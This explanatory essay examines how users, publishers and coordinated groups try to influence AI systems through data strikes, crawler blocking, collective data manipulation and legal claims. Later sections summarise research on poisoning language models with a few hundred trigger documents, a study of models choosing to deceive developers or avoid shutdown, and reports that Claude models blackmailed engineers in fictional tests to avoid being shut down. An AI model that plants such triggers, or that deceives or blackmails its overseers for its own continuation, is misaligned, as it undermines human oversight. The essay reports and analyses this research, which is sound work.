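The simulations don't include any demands, so they can't show whether a company would change its values to get its data back. A recommender has something like built-in values, mainly in what its developer trains it to maximize. In 2025, Netflix changed how much weight its system gave to plays, viewing time and thumbs ratings. A campaign might want a service to give less weight to the time people spend watching and more to whether they were glad they watched. Withholding data would not change those weights, and the company could change them at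 any time without getting any data back.

Some protests even help a company pursue the goal its users dislike. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models users who coordinate to rate items strategically so that a minority with unusual tastes gets better recommendations. If the company mainly wants people to interact with its service, the extra ratings leave it better off than honest ratings would.

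Contributors who give their data to a competitor don't need the large company to concede anything, because they can choose a competitor whose goals they already share. People who followed them to the smaller company would get a recommender with different values, though its suggestions would be slightly less accurate. The large company's recommender would not change.

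## Withholding text from language models

The owner of a website can withhold the writing of everyone who contributes to it, whereas a user of a movie recommender can withhold only her own ratings. Since 2023, many website owners have told AI developers not to crawl their sites. They rarely coordinated, and the publishers among them mostly wanted payment or less bot traffic rather than a change in how models behave. But when a developer complies, the result is much like a data strike, and researchers have used these restrictions to measure what a language model loses without the withheld text.

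### How a site refuses, and who obeys

A site can try to keep its pages out of OpenAI's training data by adding two lines to its robots.txt file, one that names GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and one that disallows every page. Martijn Koster proposed such files in 1994 after crawlers had overloaded web servers. The original text described the arrangement as "not enforced by anybody" (Rijo, *Explaining robots.txt*, 2026), and the current standard still treats the file as a request.

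A site's terms of service can make finer distinctions, such as allowing academic but not commercial use. Most crawlers ignore these terms, but violating them may give the site's owner grounds for legal action.

An owner can also set the server to block known bots. Cloudflare, whose network serves more than a fifth of web domains, offers this to all its customers. PPC Land reports that since September 15, 2026, Cloudflare has blocked training crawlers by default from pages with ads on newly added domains. The block works only if the server recognizes the bot, and a crawler can give a false name. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, report that the AI search company Perplexity has used disguised crawlers to get around robots.txt.

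The big developers' training crawlers generally obey robots.txt, according to earlier research cited in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025). AI bots as a whole appear much less compliant. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* found that 13.26% of their requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, and Digiday reported that TollBit's figure rose to 30% in the fourth quarter. TollBit sells tools for charging bots, so it benefits when publishers worry about them.

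Its figures also include page fetchers, which open a page because a chatbot's user has asked a question. In the first half of 2026, ChatGPT's fetcher reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had barred it by name. OpenAI says robots.txt "may not apply" to these visits because a person started them, while Anthropic says its fetcher follows robots.txt. ChatGPT can therefore open and summarize a newspaper article for a reader even if the newspaper has blocked GPTBot from collecting its articles.

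### Withdrawn text and surviving copies

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues measured the first wave of websites refusing AI crawlers in *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a study for the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits training data. They examined 14,000 web domains that supply text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public collections widely used for training. The share of tokens in these collections from sites that completely barred at least one AI-related crawler rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest domains, it rose within a year from under 3% to 20–33%, and for news sites in that group it reached nearly 45%.

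Each developer lost less than that, because a site counted as restricted even if it barred only one crawler. In the largest C4 domains, owners barred OpenAI from 25.9% of tokens, Anthropic from 13.3% and Meta from 4.1%. Terms of service restricted far more text, about 45% of C4, and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt.

More recent counts cover sites rather than tokens, so they don't directly measure how much text has become unavailable. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked the 10,000 most popular websites on November 25, 2026, and could read the robots.txt files of 6,368. Of those, 16.8% barred GPTBot and 17.8% barred the crawler of Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose web archive underlies all three collections that Longpre and colleagues studied. AnswerIndex first reported 25.2% for GPTBot because it counted sites that denied it access to the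 file as barring the crawler. Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler may treat those sites as having no restrictions.

News publishers refuse much more often. In May 2026 Dow Jones, which owns The Wall Street Journal, barred all bots except those on an approved list. The list includes three OpenAI bots; OpenAI has a licensing deal worth more than $250 million with Dow Jones's parent, News Corp. Dow Jones told Deck and Tameez that the rule is a signal to other companies that they must negotiate for access. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers now bar bots by default.

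Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers, according to PPC Land. Publishers lose these visits without knowing whether blocking the crawlers has made any model worse.

A refusal also leaves old copies in place. Common Crawl has collected pages since 2008 and checks a site's robots.txt only when it visits. The C4 dataset comes from Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl, so it still contains pages from a newspaper that barred AI crawlers in 2023. The refusal doesn't affect models already trained on the text either.

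Other websites may hold copies of withheld text. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed every site that had opted out by January 2025 from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. They searched the collection before and after the removal for runs of 50 tokens that also appeared in New York Times articles. The share of documents containing a match fell by about a quarter, from 0.354% to 0.267%. Many of the remaining matches came from blogs and other sites that had republished the newspaper's work.

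### What a model loses

Fan and her colleagues measured how much worse a developer's models would perform if it obeyed every opt-out, a difference they call the data compliance gap. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. One model learned from all of FineWeb-Edu, and another from a version without opted-out sites, which had 8% fewer tokens. For a third, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which cut about another 4%.

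On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the three models averaged nearly the same score. The model trained on all the text scored 42.5%, the one trained without opted-out text 42.8%, and the one trained without news 42.6%. The slight lead of the model without opted-out text over the model trained on everything comes entirely from one test, working out what a pronoun refers to, where it scored 57.5% against 52.2%. On the other nine tests, the model trained on everything was slightly ahead, 41.4% to 41.1%.

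These models were too weak for some of the tests to be informative. On one test with five choices per question, both models scored about 20%, no better than guessing. Each model was also trained on 100 billion tokens regardless of what had been removed, so other pages replaced the missing ones. A developer that already uses all the text it can find would have no replacements and would train on less text. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of text, losing 8% of the text raises error by about 4%.

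The researchers also tried adding restricted text late in training. They took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without documents from the most prominent opted-out sites in one field. This costs less than training a new model from scratch and resembles what a company might do after buying a license.

| Test | Permitted text only (%) | With restricted text from that field (%) |
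|---|---|---|
| News: questions from Reuters articles | 65.1 | 64.6 |
| News: facts that changed over time | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| Medicine: questions from research papers | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Medicine: health and science claims | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| Science: questions from textbooks | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Fan and colleagues saw a consistent benefit only in medicine. Publishers of medical text might therefore have more leverage than newspapers, but the evidence is thin. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 62% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the gain on research papers could be due to chance. In a shorter version of the experiment, adding medical text lowered the score on the same test from 57.4% to 57.0%. The restricted medical sites also supplied about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion from the news sites, which may partly explain why medicine mattered more.

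The tests used small models, which memorize less, so they probably understate what a large model would lose. Fan and colleagues also warn that they could not properly test scientific reasoning at this size. Even so, the model trained without the withheld text scored lower on four-choice questions about the contents of New York Times articles, with 27.5% against 28.9% for the model trained on everything. Guessing would score 25%, so withholding the text removed about a third of the small margin over guessing.

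Larger projects also suggest that developers can manage without restricted text. In 2025 Kandpal and colleagues released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, and used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma. Overall, the Comma models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computation. They were stronger on coding and academic knowledge but weaker on some tests of common sense, perhaps because people seldom put an open license on casual writing. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the Comma models were well behind the best models of 2025.

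Apertus, which Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released the same year, is a closer test of what happens when developers obey robots.txt. Its developers applied current opt-outs to old copies of the web and still had about 15 trillion tokens, enough to train models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The models' average scores on general language tests were close to those of Llama 3.1 models of similar size. But Apertus and Llama differ in many ways besides their data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of opt-outs as Fan's experiment does.

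### What developers can use instead

A company facing a real strike would also look for replacement text. It could use an existing model to write synthetic data, for example by turning a textbook chapter into a thousand exercises. This gets more out of the text the company already has, but the model can't supply the results of an election or drug trial it has no information about. The company could also buy archives, and Fan's results suggest that it could buy selectively, licensing medical journals while doing without most newspapers.

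Chat logs are another source of training text, and in some ways a better one than the web. Longpre and colleagues found that much web text does not match what people ask chatbots to do, whereas a company's own logs contain exactly those requests. ChatGPT users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but a publisher can't opt out for them. If a user who has not opted out pastes in an article and asks for a summary, the text may reach OpenAI even though the publisher has blocked its crawler, GPTBot.

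Developers need less human writing to train models in mathematics and programming, because a program can check the answers. They can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem many times and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this method had raised a model's score on a hard high-school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, with no human-written solutions used during this training. The model had already been pretrained on human text, so the method reduces the need for human writing but doesn't eliminate it. It also doesn't work for questions no program can grade, such as whether a reply to a grieving person is kind.

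Strikers therefore have the most leverage where facts are new, expertise is rare or few people write in the language. Removing all the news sites, however, did not hurt Fan's models even on tests about changing facts and politics, because other pages had repeated the facts. Other pages could not yet have repeated a story that appeared an hour ago, but a chatbot usually gets such a story by opening the page rather than from training. To withhold it, a newspaper would also have to block search crawlers and page fetchers, and would then disappear from ChatGPT's search answers.

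Expert writing is harder to replace when only a few journals publish it. Text in small languages is also harder to replace, since one newspaper and one online encyclopedia may account for much of the carefully edited writing. Fan and colleagues studied an English collection, so their near-zero gap may not hold for Icelandic or Welsh. The owners of text in a small language could also coordinate fairly easily, though a worse model would most affect the people who speak that language.

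### Bargaining together

Even owners of scarce text have trouble selling it for what it is worth. Buyers cannot judge information without seeing it, and once they have seen it, they may no longer need to pay. Information also costs almost nothing to copy, so competition among sellers pushes its price toward zero. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that AI makes this worse by letting the companies with the most capital extract value from all public information. If writers and researchers get little in return, they may publish less or keep more of their work secret.

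One proposal is for journalists, scientists, online communities and others to pool their information under representatives they trust, who would negotiate with AI developers. The representatives could ask for payment, but also for limits on how developers use the resulting models and for regular reports. Members would have to block other ways of getting the same text, since a developer has no reason to negotiate for what it can collect free from another site.

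In the United States, antitrust law is a serious obstacle. Competitors who agree on a price, or agree not to sell until they get it, may be breaking the law even if the buyer is far richer than they are. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their pay. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to create a safe harbor, a rule specifying which kinds of joint bargaining are legal.

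A group that demanded a change in values instead of money might have a better legal case. In 1982 the same court protected a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi by civil rights campaigners who wanted political change. But publishers that asked for both honesty tests and license fees would resemble the lawyers more than the campaigners.

Vincent and colleagues mention free riding only in a footnote, although it could break up a coalition quickly. Suppose ten medical publishers' archives are together worth $100 million to a developer, and any one archive would provide 80% of that value. If the publishers bargain together and capture the full value, each gets $10 million. A publisher that makes a separate deal could ask for up to $80 million, leaving the other nine with only $20 million worth of text to sell. Website owners already face a version of this problem. *AI Crawler Access for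 AEO and GEO* (2026) describes research that found a small but growing number of sites explicitly inviting AI crawlers while others turned them away.

A binding contract could stop members from making separate deals, but it would also make the group look more like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues concede that collective action by labor could create a cartel that harms the market. A coalition would have the best chance where a few organizations control text that nobody else can supply.

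### Whether missing text can change a model's values

Withholding text mainly affects the factual information a model can provide. If every cardiology journal withheld its articles, a chatbot might give worse answers about heart drugs, but it would not admit uncertainty more often or flatter users less, because developers set much of that behavior after pretraining. Fan and colleagues did not test tone or refusals.

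A coalition whose text makes a model more capable could try to change the model's values by attaching conditions to the text's use. For example, medical publishers might license new research only to developers that let independent doctors audit their chatbots' advice. Publishers could enforce this condition only while the developer still needed new text from them, such as reports of next year's trials, because they can't take back an archive that a model has already learned from. None of the publishers that Deck and Tameez describe has announced such a condition, and News Corp's chief executive has said he wants AI companies to pay for its journalism or face a lawsuit.

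Withheld text can also help outsiders check a model. Vincent and colleagues point out that auditors need information the model has not seen, since it may do well on public questions whose answers were in its training data. A hospital group could keep a few thousand unpublished cases for this purpose without persuading anyone else to strike.

Withholding text could make models worse in ways the strikers would dislike, because careful sources are withdrawing much faster than careless ones. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared the robots.txt files of 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites, classified by ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. At least one AI crawler was barred by 60.0% of the reputable sites, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites.

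For GPTBot alone, the figures were over 50% and under 5%. Suppose a collection of news pages is 90% reputable and 10% misinformation. If half of the reputable pages and 5% of the misinformation pages disappear, misinformation makes up about 17% of what remains. A real collection would probably change less, because developers filter out poor sources and news is only a small part of their text.

Fan's experiment offers some evidence that such a shift could matter for honesty. The model trained without opted-out text was noticeably worse at recognizing claims that someone had altered to make them false, and Fan and colleagues suggest that training on newspaper articles helps a model resist such claims. The model was small and lacked the later training that teaches a chatbot how to answer, and a developer might fix the weakness during that training. A developer could also pay for the missing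 articles, as OpenAI did with News Corp's. Universities and small companies are less able to pay, so their models would be the most likely to learn from the text that remains after careful publishers withdraw theirs.

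## Small groups that coordinate the data they supply

People who coordinate the data they supply can sometimes change a model's output directly, whereas a newspaper that blocks a crawler leaves the developer to decide how to fill the gap. Coordinated contributors may also need far fewer participants than a campaign to withhold data. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) named this tactic "algorithmic collective action" and developed a mathematical theory of it. The group changes its own data according to a shared plan so that a model trained on the data serves the group's goal. It makes no demand of the company, which may never learn of the campaign.

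### Why a rare signal needs few people

The main example is a website for freelancers, where software labels each résumé with the person's skills. Some freelancers agree to add the same unusual symbol to their résumés and to give "web developer" as their skill. The company trains its software on everyone's résumés, including theirs. If the plan works, the software will label any résumé with the symbol as a web developer's.

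The success rate, S, is the chance that an ordinary person's résumé would get the target label if someone added the symbol to it. Hardt and colleagues proved that this rate cannot fall below a level that depends on the size of the group. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, state the bound as:

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) / α] × ξ × [(1 − ε)Δ + ε] / (1 − 2ε)

- α (alpha) is the fraction of the population that takes part.
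- ξ (xi) is the fraction of ordinary résumés that already contain the signal, here the symbol.
- Δ (delta) is the largest margin by which ordinary résumés with the signal favor some other label over the target, from 0 to 1.
- ε (epsilon) measures how far the trained model is from the best possible one for its data, with 0 as the best.

In 2024 Hardt and colleagues corrected the part of their bound that involves ε, but the correction makes no difference when ε is zero.

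Suppose 100 of 100,000 freelancers take part, so α is 0.001. Suppose also that the symbol appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary résumés, Δ is 0.5 and ε is 0. The bound is then 1 − (999 × 0.0001 × 0.5), or about 95%. The product of the first two factors is the number of ordinary résumés with the symbol divided by the number of résumés from the group, or about 10/100. The other 99,890 résumés hardly matter, because they contain no evidence about what the symbol means.

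With a more common symbol, the group has to outnumber many more ordinary résumés. The table shows how large the group must be to guarantee a 95% success rate, with the same Δ and ε.

| Ordinary résumés that contain the signal | Group needed | People out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 990 |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 9,091 |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 50,000 |
| All | 91% | 90,909 |

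Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 real résumés from a freelancing site. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times, altering a random share of 25,000 training résumés, and then tested it by adding the symbol to résumés it had not seen. The group consistently controlled the model's predictions with fewer than 125 altered résumés, or 0.5% of the total. The group had less control when the model had less training, so a company can't protect itself just by training more thoroughly.

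Members of this group changed both the text and its label. Contributors may be unable to change labels if the company assigns them, though paid raters could. Hardt and colleagues also tested a group that could only add the symbol, and only to résumés already in the target category. This group needed to alter about 10% of that category, or between 1% and 5% of all résumés, to reliably add the target skill to the model's list, and even then it could not reliably make that skill the top prediction. A company that noticed the symbol could delete it from every résumé before training.

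The free-rider problem is easier to solve in small groups. In a model that Hardt and colleagues adapted from Olson, each member who takes part bears a cost c, and people who stay out still get a fraction γ of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile once the success rate exceeds c / (1 − γ). If c is 0.1 and γ is 0.8, the threshold is a success rate of 50%, which ten participants would guarantee in the example above. But anyone who learned the symbol could use it later without having helped, which would bring γ close to 1 and remove the reason to join. The group would therefore want to keep its symbol secret, which would make recruiting harder.

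A group might instead want the software to ignore something, such as a person's sex, which Hardt and colleagues call erasing a signal. This is closer to changing a built-in value because it affects how the model treats everyone, but it takes many more people. If information about sex shifts the probability of the most affected label by an average of one percentage point, the group would need about 17% of the population to guarantee that the software ignores it for 90% of people. If the average shift is five points, the group would need half the population. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) adds the goal of stopping a model from linking a signal with a particular label, and gives bounds that a group can calculate for itself.

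### Playlists, rival groups and mistakes

Music fans could use the same principle without lying. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans who each added the same new song to a playlist they already owned. The simulation used a recommender from the streaming service Deezer, trained on Spotify playlists. The recommender learns which songs tend to follow which, and it shows listeners only the few most likely to come next. The new song therefore faced little competition when fans put it right after a rarely used track, much like freelancers with a rare symbol. Putting it in the same position in every playlist had almost no effect.

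When the group chose the song's position in each playlist well, as few as 60 playlists got it up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often. Those playlists made up less than 0.01% of the training data, and the song was recommended for up to 25 times that share of playlists, which is still fewer than one in 400. The harm to listeners was small. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the song's recommendations replaced one that the listener would have found relevant.

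These results assume that only one group is active. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, repeated the résumé experiment with two groups. Groups that wanted the same label but used different symbols did not noticeably reduce each other's success. When groups wanted different labels, a success rate of nearly 100% could fall to about 25%.

Some of these conflicts were accidental. In one case the groups had chosen different symbols, but the model's software treated the two unfamiliar characters as identical. One group then needed about twice as many participants as the other to succeed. Groups that keep their plans secret could not discover such a clash beforehand.

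Members can also get the instructions wrong. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan and colleagues found that the success rate of a group making up 0.5% of the population could fall from nearly 100% to below 60% when many members used both the wrong symbol and the wrong label. A group half that size did better with 10% of its members making mistakes than the larger group did with 40%. In a training set of 20,000 résumés, about 45 correct résumés therefore beat about 60, probably because the larger group's mistakes taught the model conflicting labels. Mistakes in the symbol alone did much less harm. Organizers may gain more from giving clear instructions than from recruiting more members.

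A company may make coordination harder without intending to if it trains its model with differential privacy, which limits how much the model can reveal about any one person. In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) studied a version in which the company caps each record's influence on the model and adds random noise. On all four datasets they tried, including the résumés, stronger privacy meant a group needed more members to succeed. It also made the company's model less accurate, which would be a serious drawback of using it as a defense, and they found no evidence that any company uses it for this purpose.

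### What a few hundred documents can do to a language model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a small group could influence a chatbot, even though chatbots learn from trillions of tokens. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 altered documents were enough to make each model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. The largest models needed no more altered documents than the smallest, though they had learned from more than 20 times as much ordinary text.

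Hardt's bound suggests that this is because the group's influence depends on its share of the documents that contain its signal. If a phrase never occurs in ordinary text, adding another trillion tokens of ordinary text doesn't reduce that share.

It is less clear that such a behavior would last in a real product. Souly and colleagues implanted a similar behavior in another model and found that further training on ordinary text slowly weakened it. They did not test whether these behaviors would survive the full training a developer gives a chatbot after pretraining.

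A triggered quirk is also not a value, because a value affects what a model does in situations that nobody listed in advance, and the gibberish appeared only with the phrase. If campaigners taught a chatbot to admit uncertainty whenever a question contained a word they had made up, people outside the campaign would never see the difference. The word's rarity would make the behavior easy to implant but would also limit it to questions containing that word. To make the chatbot admit uncertainty to everyone, the campaigners would have to compete with ordinary text on every subject, as in the last row of the table, where the group needs 91% of the population. That figure is for a simple classifier and would not carry over directly to a language model.

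Hardt and colleagues proved that a group could steer a model much more broadly if it could watch the model and change its own data after every step of training. Outsiders don't have that kind of access to ChatGPT or Claude.

### Stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

Language models may still learn general habits from their training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added invented documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved well in the documents for one model and badly in those for the other. These documents made up about 1% of the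 training text.

The researchers then gave the models thousands of questions, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown.

| Text about AI | Misaligned choices in situations like those in the invented documents | Misaligned choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
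| Bad behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows suggest that the public already influences models without trying to. People who wrote about dangerous AI, in novels or in safety research, seem to have made this model more likely to choose the misaligned action. But the documents about good behavior had a much larger effect, which carried over to situations those documents had not covered.

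The benefit also survived further training of all four models on the same example conversations and preference data. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about good behavior. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about bad behavior now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues think early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away.

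The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than working as an agent. Tice and colleagues also didn't use the kinds of reinforcement learning that are now common at leading developers.

Most importantly for outside groups, the researchers chose all of the training text. GPT-6 Astra learned from more than 10 trillion tokens, so 1% would be at least 100 billion. Writing that many in a year would take about 274,000 people, each producing 1,000 tokens a day. A campaign could have AI write the documents, as Tice and colleagues did. A large model might also need less than 1%, but they leave that question open.

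Timing also matters, and only a developer can decide when a model is trained on a given text. When the researchers added text about good behavior only at the very end of pretraining, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after the later training. That was nearly as low as the 13.2% they got by adding ten times as much text throughout pretraining.

One outside group, Aaron Silverbook and a team at Hyperstition, curated hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI, which Tice and colleagues used in some of the training for these experiments. This is a promising example of organized contributors shaping a model's behavior through text. But the group donated the stories and had no leverage, since the researchers could have declined them or generated their own.

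Anthropic has used the same idea on Claude. In fictional tests, models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases, according to an Anthropic passage that skybrian quoted in *Teaching Claude why*. To address this, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' own misbehavior on one such test to about zero. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like the test improved the score but not the results of separate audits.

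According to *How Anthropic aligns its models*, Anthropic concluded that the blackmail came from the pretrained model and not from faulty rewards in later training. The later training consisted mostly of ordinary chats and did not cover tasks that involved using tools. Evidently, what a model learned from the public can still affect its behavior where later training has gaps. But once Anthropic noticed this gap, it trained on texts it chose to fill it, and by its account no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test.

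A campaign's writing would have to get through several such stages. Developers can filter it out first. Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI with a list of blocked terms, which flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. Developers can then train the model on their own written principles. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained a model on documents generated from a constitution, then on answers they had checked for consistency with it, and finally with reinforcement learning in which a second model judged each answer against it. Each of these training stages would have worked against anything contrary to the constitution that the model had learned from a campaign's stories.

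Behavior is more likely to survive later training if the two don't conflict. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that current methods may leave a behavior in place if it fits the character the model learned in pretraining. Outsiders are therefore most likely to influence matters that a developer has overlooked or doesn't mind. Most organized protests try to overturn a rule the developer cares about, which is where outsiders are least likely to succeed.

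### Propaganda and the case against poisoning

Governments and companies can bias chatbots with any method that citizens can use to make them kinder. Propagandists have some advantages over volunteers. They can pay their writers, so they don't have to persuade free riders to join, and they can generate text with AI. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that misinformation sites also rarely block AI crawlers. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would affect about 0.27% of the Dolma collection.

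Propagandists also face the same obstacles as other outsiders. A false claim about a major war has to compete with many accurate articles, though one about an obscure official might have no competition. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, documents about badly behaved AI raised misaligned choices by only six percentage points. The harm disappeared after later training, except in some versions where the researchers added the documents late, which a propagandist could not arrange. These experiments concerned an AI system's own conduct, so they are weak evidence about how well propaganda on elections or wars would work.

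Citizens could try to counter propaganda with their own campaign. The experiments with two groups suggest that both campaigns would be less effective as a result, and that the larger one would often win. Volunteers would be at a disadvantage against a government that can publish millions of pages.

Campaigners who want to stay respectable also face legal obstacles. Their risk under US computer-fraud law probably depends on what they do. Fans who add a song to their own playlists are using the service more or less as intended, but people who create fake accounts or tamper with someone else's website are much more exposed. A freelancer who claims a skill she lacks may also be deceiving her clients, whatever she thinks of the company's software.

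Karan and colleagues object that security research usually calls anyone who manipulates a model an attacker and anyone who stops them a defender. They argue that this language assumes the model is good for everyone, when it may be biased against the people trying to change it. They don't claim that all collective action is beneficial. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner offer one way to limit the harm it can do, which is to let each fan make at most one change to a playlist and to measure what other listeners and artists lose.

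The ethical case against poisoning is strongest where it affects people who never agreed to it. If the résumé plan works, a qualified web developer may lose a job to someone who knew the right symbol. Anyone who discovers a hidden trigger in a chatbot can use it, including people with worse intentions than the group that planted it. Boycotters and strikers have to state their demands in public, but the people affected by poisoning cannot argue with a campaign they have never heard of. Campaigners who publish honest stories about AI under their own names avoid most of these objections, though developers can then easily find the stories and leave them out of the training data.

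## Performers and artists with legal claims on their work

An actor can sue a company that puts her face in a video without permission, which gives her leverage over developers that a volunteer writing stories about well-behaved AI lacks. Most American states recognize a right of publicity, which lets people object when others use their name, face or voice commercially. Copyright gives authors, artists and studios similar claims over their works and characters. In autumn 2025, people with such claims objected to Sora 2, an OpenAI model that made realistic video and sound from a written description. Within three weeks OpenAI had changed what Sora would generate.

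### Faces and characters in Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, in an invitation-only app with a feed like TikTok's. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), Sora would refuse to depict real people unless they had agreed through a feature called cameo, which captured a user's face and voice and let that user decide who could use them in videos. One set of filters checked each prompt, and another checked the finished video in case a user's wording got past the first.

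Sora's filters sometimes failed, and users generated the actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice without his consent. The app also let people depict the dead, and it soon filled with videos of historical figures doing things they would never have done.

OpenAI required copyright owners to opt out if they did not want Sora 2 to use their fictional characters. It refused blanket requests covering all of a studio's or artist's works and expected owners to report specific violations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*. Users soon shared clips such as one of SpongeBob SquarePants preparing illegal drugs. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, told NPR that owners could not feasibly find every use of their material (MPR News, 2025). Despite the rule against blanket requests, the talent agency WME told OpenAI that all its clients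 were opting out.

Three days after the launch, Altman made a concession to the owners of characters. In *Sora update #1*, he promised them control "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the power to forbid any use of a character. He also offered to share revenue with owners who allowed use, and warned that some forbidden videos would still get through.

The best-known protests came too late to explain that promise. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, issued its statement on October 6, according to eWeek's *Hollywood Agencies and Studios Push Back on Sora 2*, and the agency CAA attacked Sora later that week. But OpenAI had been in contact with agencies and studios about the opt-out since the launch, and studios had recently sued the makers of other image and video generators, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly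 When Copyright Backlash Hits*. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work a company willfully infringes, so infringing a thousand works could cost a company $150 million, even if it lost no customers.

OpenAI made its next concession on October 16, when it agreed to pause demeaning videos of the late Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter, Bernice King, complained about them. It said representatives of other historical figures could also ask it to block those figures' likenesses, according to Fortune (2025). Users could still make videos of figures whose families had not asked, and OpenAI cited free speech as a reason to allow them.

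Cranston had taken his complaint to SAG-AFTRA. On October 20 he, the union, OpenAI and three talent-industry organizations published a joint statement. In it OpenAI expressed regret, said it had strengthened its filters, and promised to respond quickly to complaints (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). All the signatories endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a bill to ban unauthorized digital replicas across the United States. OpenAI already required consent from living people, so Cranston and the union had won better enforcement of an existing rule. The statement did not provide for audits, payments or penalties. The union's president, Sean Astin, said the policy "must be durable" and called for legal protections.

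| Subject | Rule at launch | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Living public figures | Blocked without consent, but some got through | Same rule, with stronger filters |
| Historical figures | Allowed | Estates could ask OpenAI to block them |
| Copyrighted characters | Allowed unless the owner opted out | Blocked unless the owner agreed |
| People in uploaded photos | Restricted | Allowed from March 2026 if the uploader said they had consented |

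Some outside evidence suggests that the filters improved. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that Sora refused to depict "Zelensky" but had at least once produced a lookalike of Ukraine's president from the phrase "Ukrainian war chief". NewsGuard could not repeat the result on October 15 and 16, according to The Decoder. In OpenAI's tests before launch, the filters caught 98.4% of sexual videos that used a person's likeness and wrongly blocked 2.4% of harmless ones. OpenAI published no such figures for unauthorized depictions of celebrities or characters, so outsiders could not measure how much the October changes helped.

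### What became of the new rules

Few copyright owners seemed to be opting in at first, according to a lawyer quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Sora 2 Copyright Calculations Highlight New Role for Agencies as Risk Whisperers* (2025). Disney later agreed to let OpenAI's users generate its characters as part of a $1 billion deal. Disney could negotiate this because OpenAI now needed its permission.

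On March 23, 2026, OpenAI's protections for public figures were still in place, but the company loosened those for everyone else in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). Users could upload photos of friends and family after declaring that the people in them had consented. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos, but someone could still upload a former partner's photo and lie about her consent, and she would have no agency or union watching for misuse.

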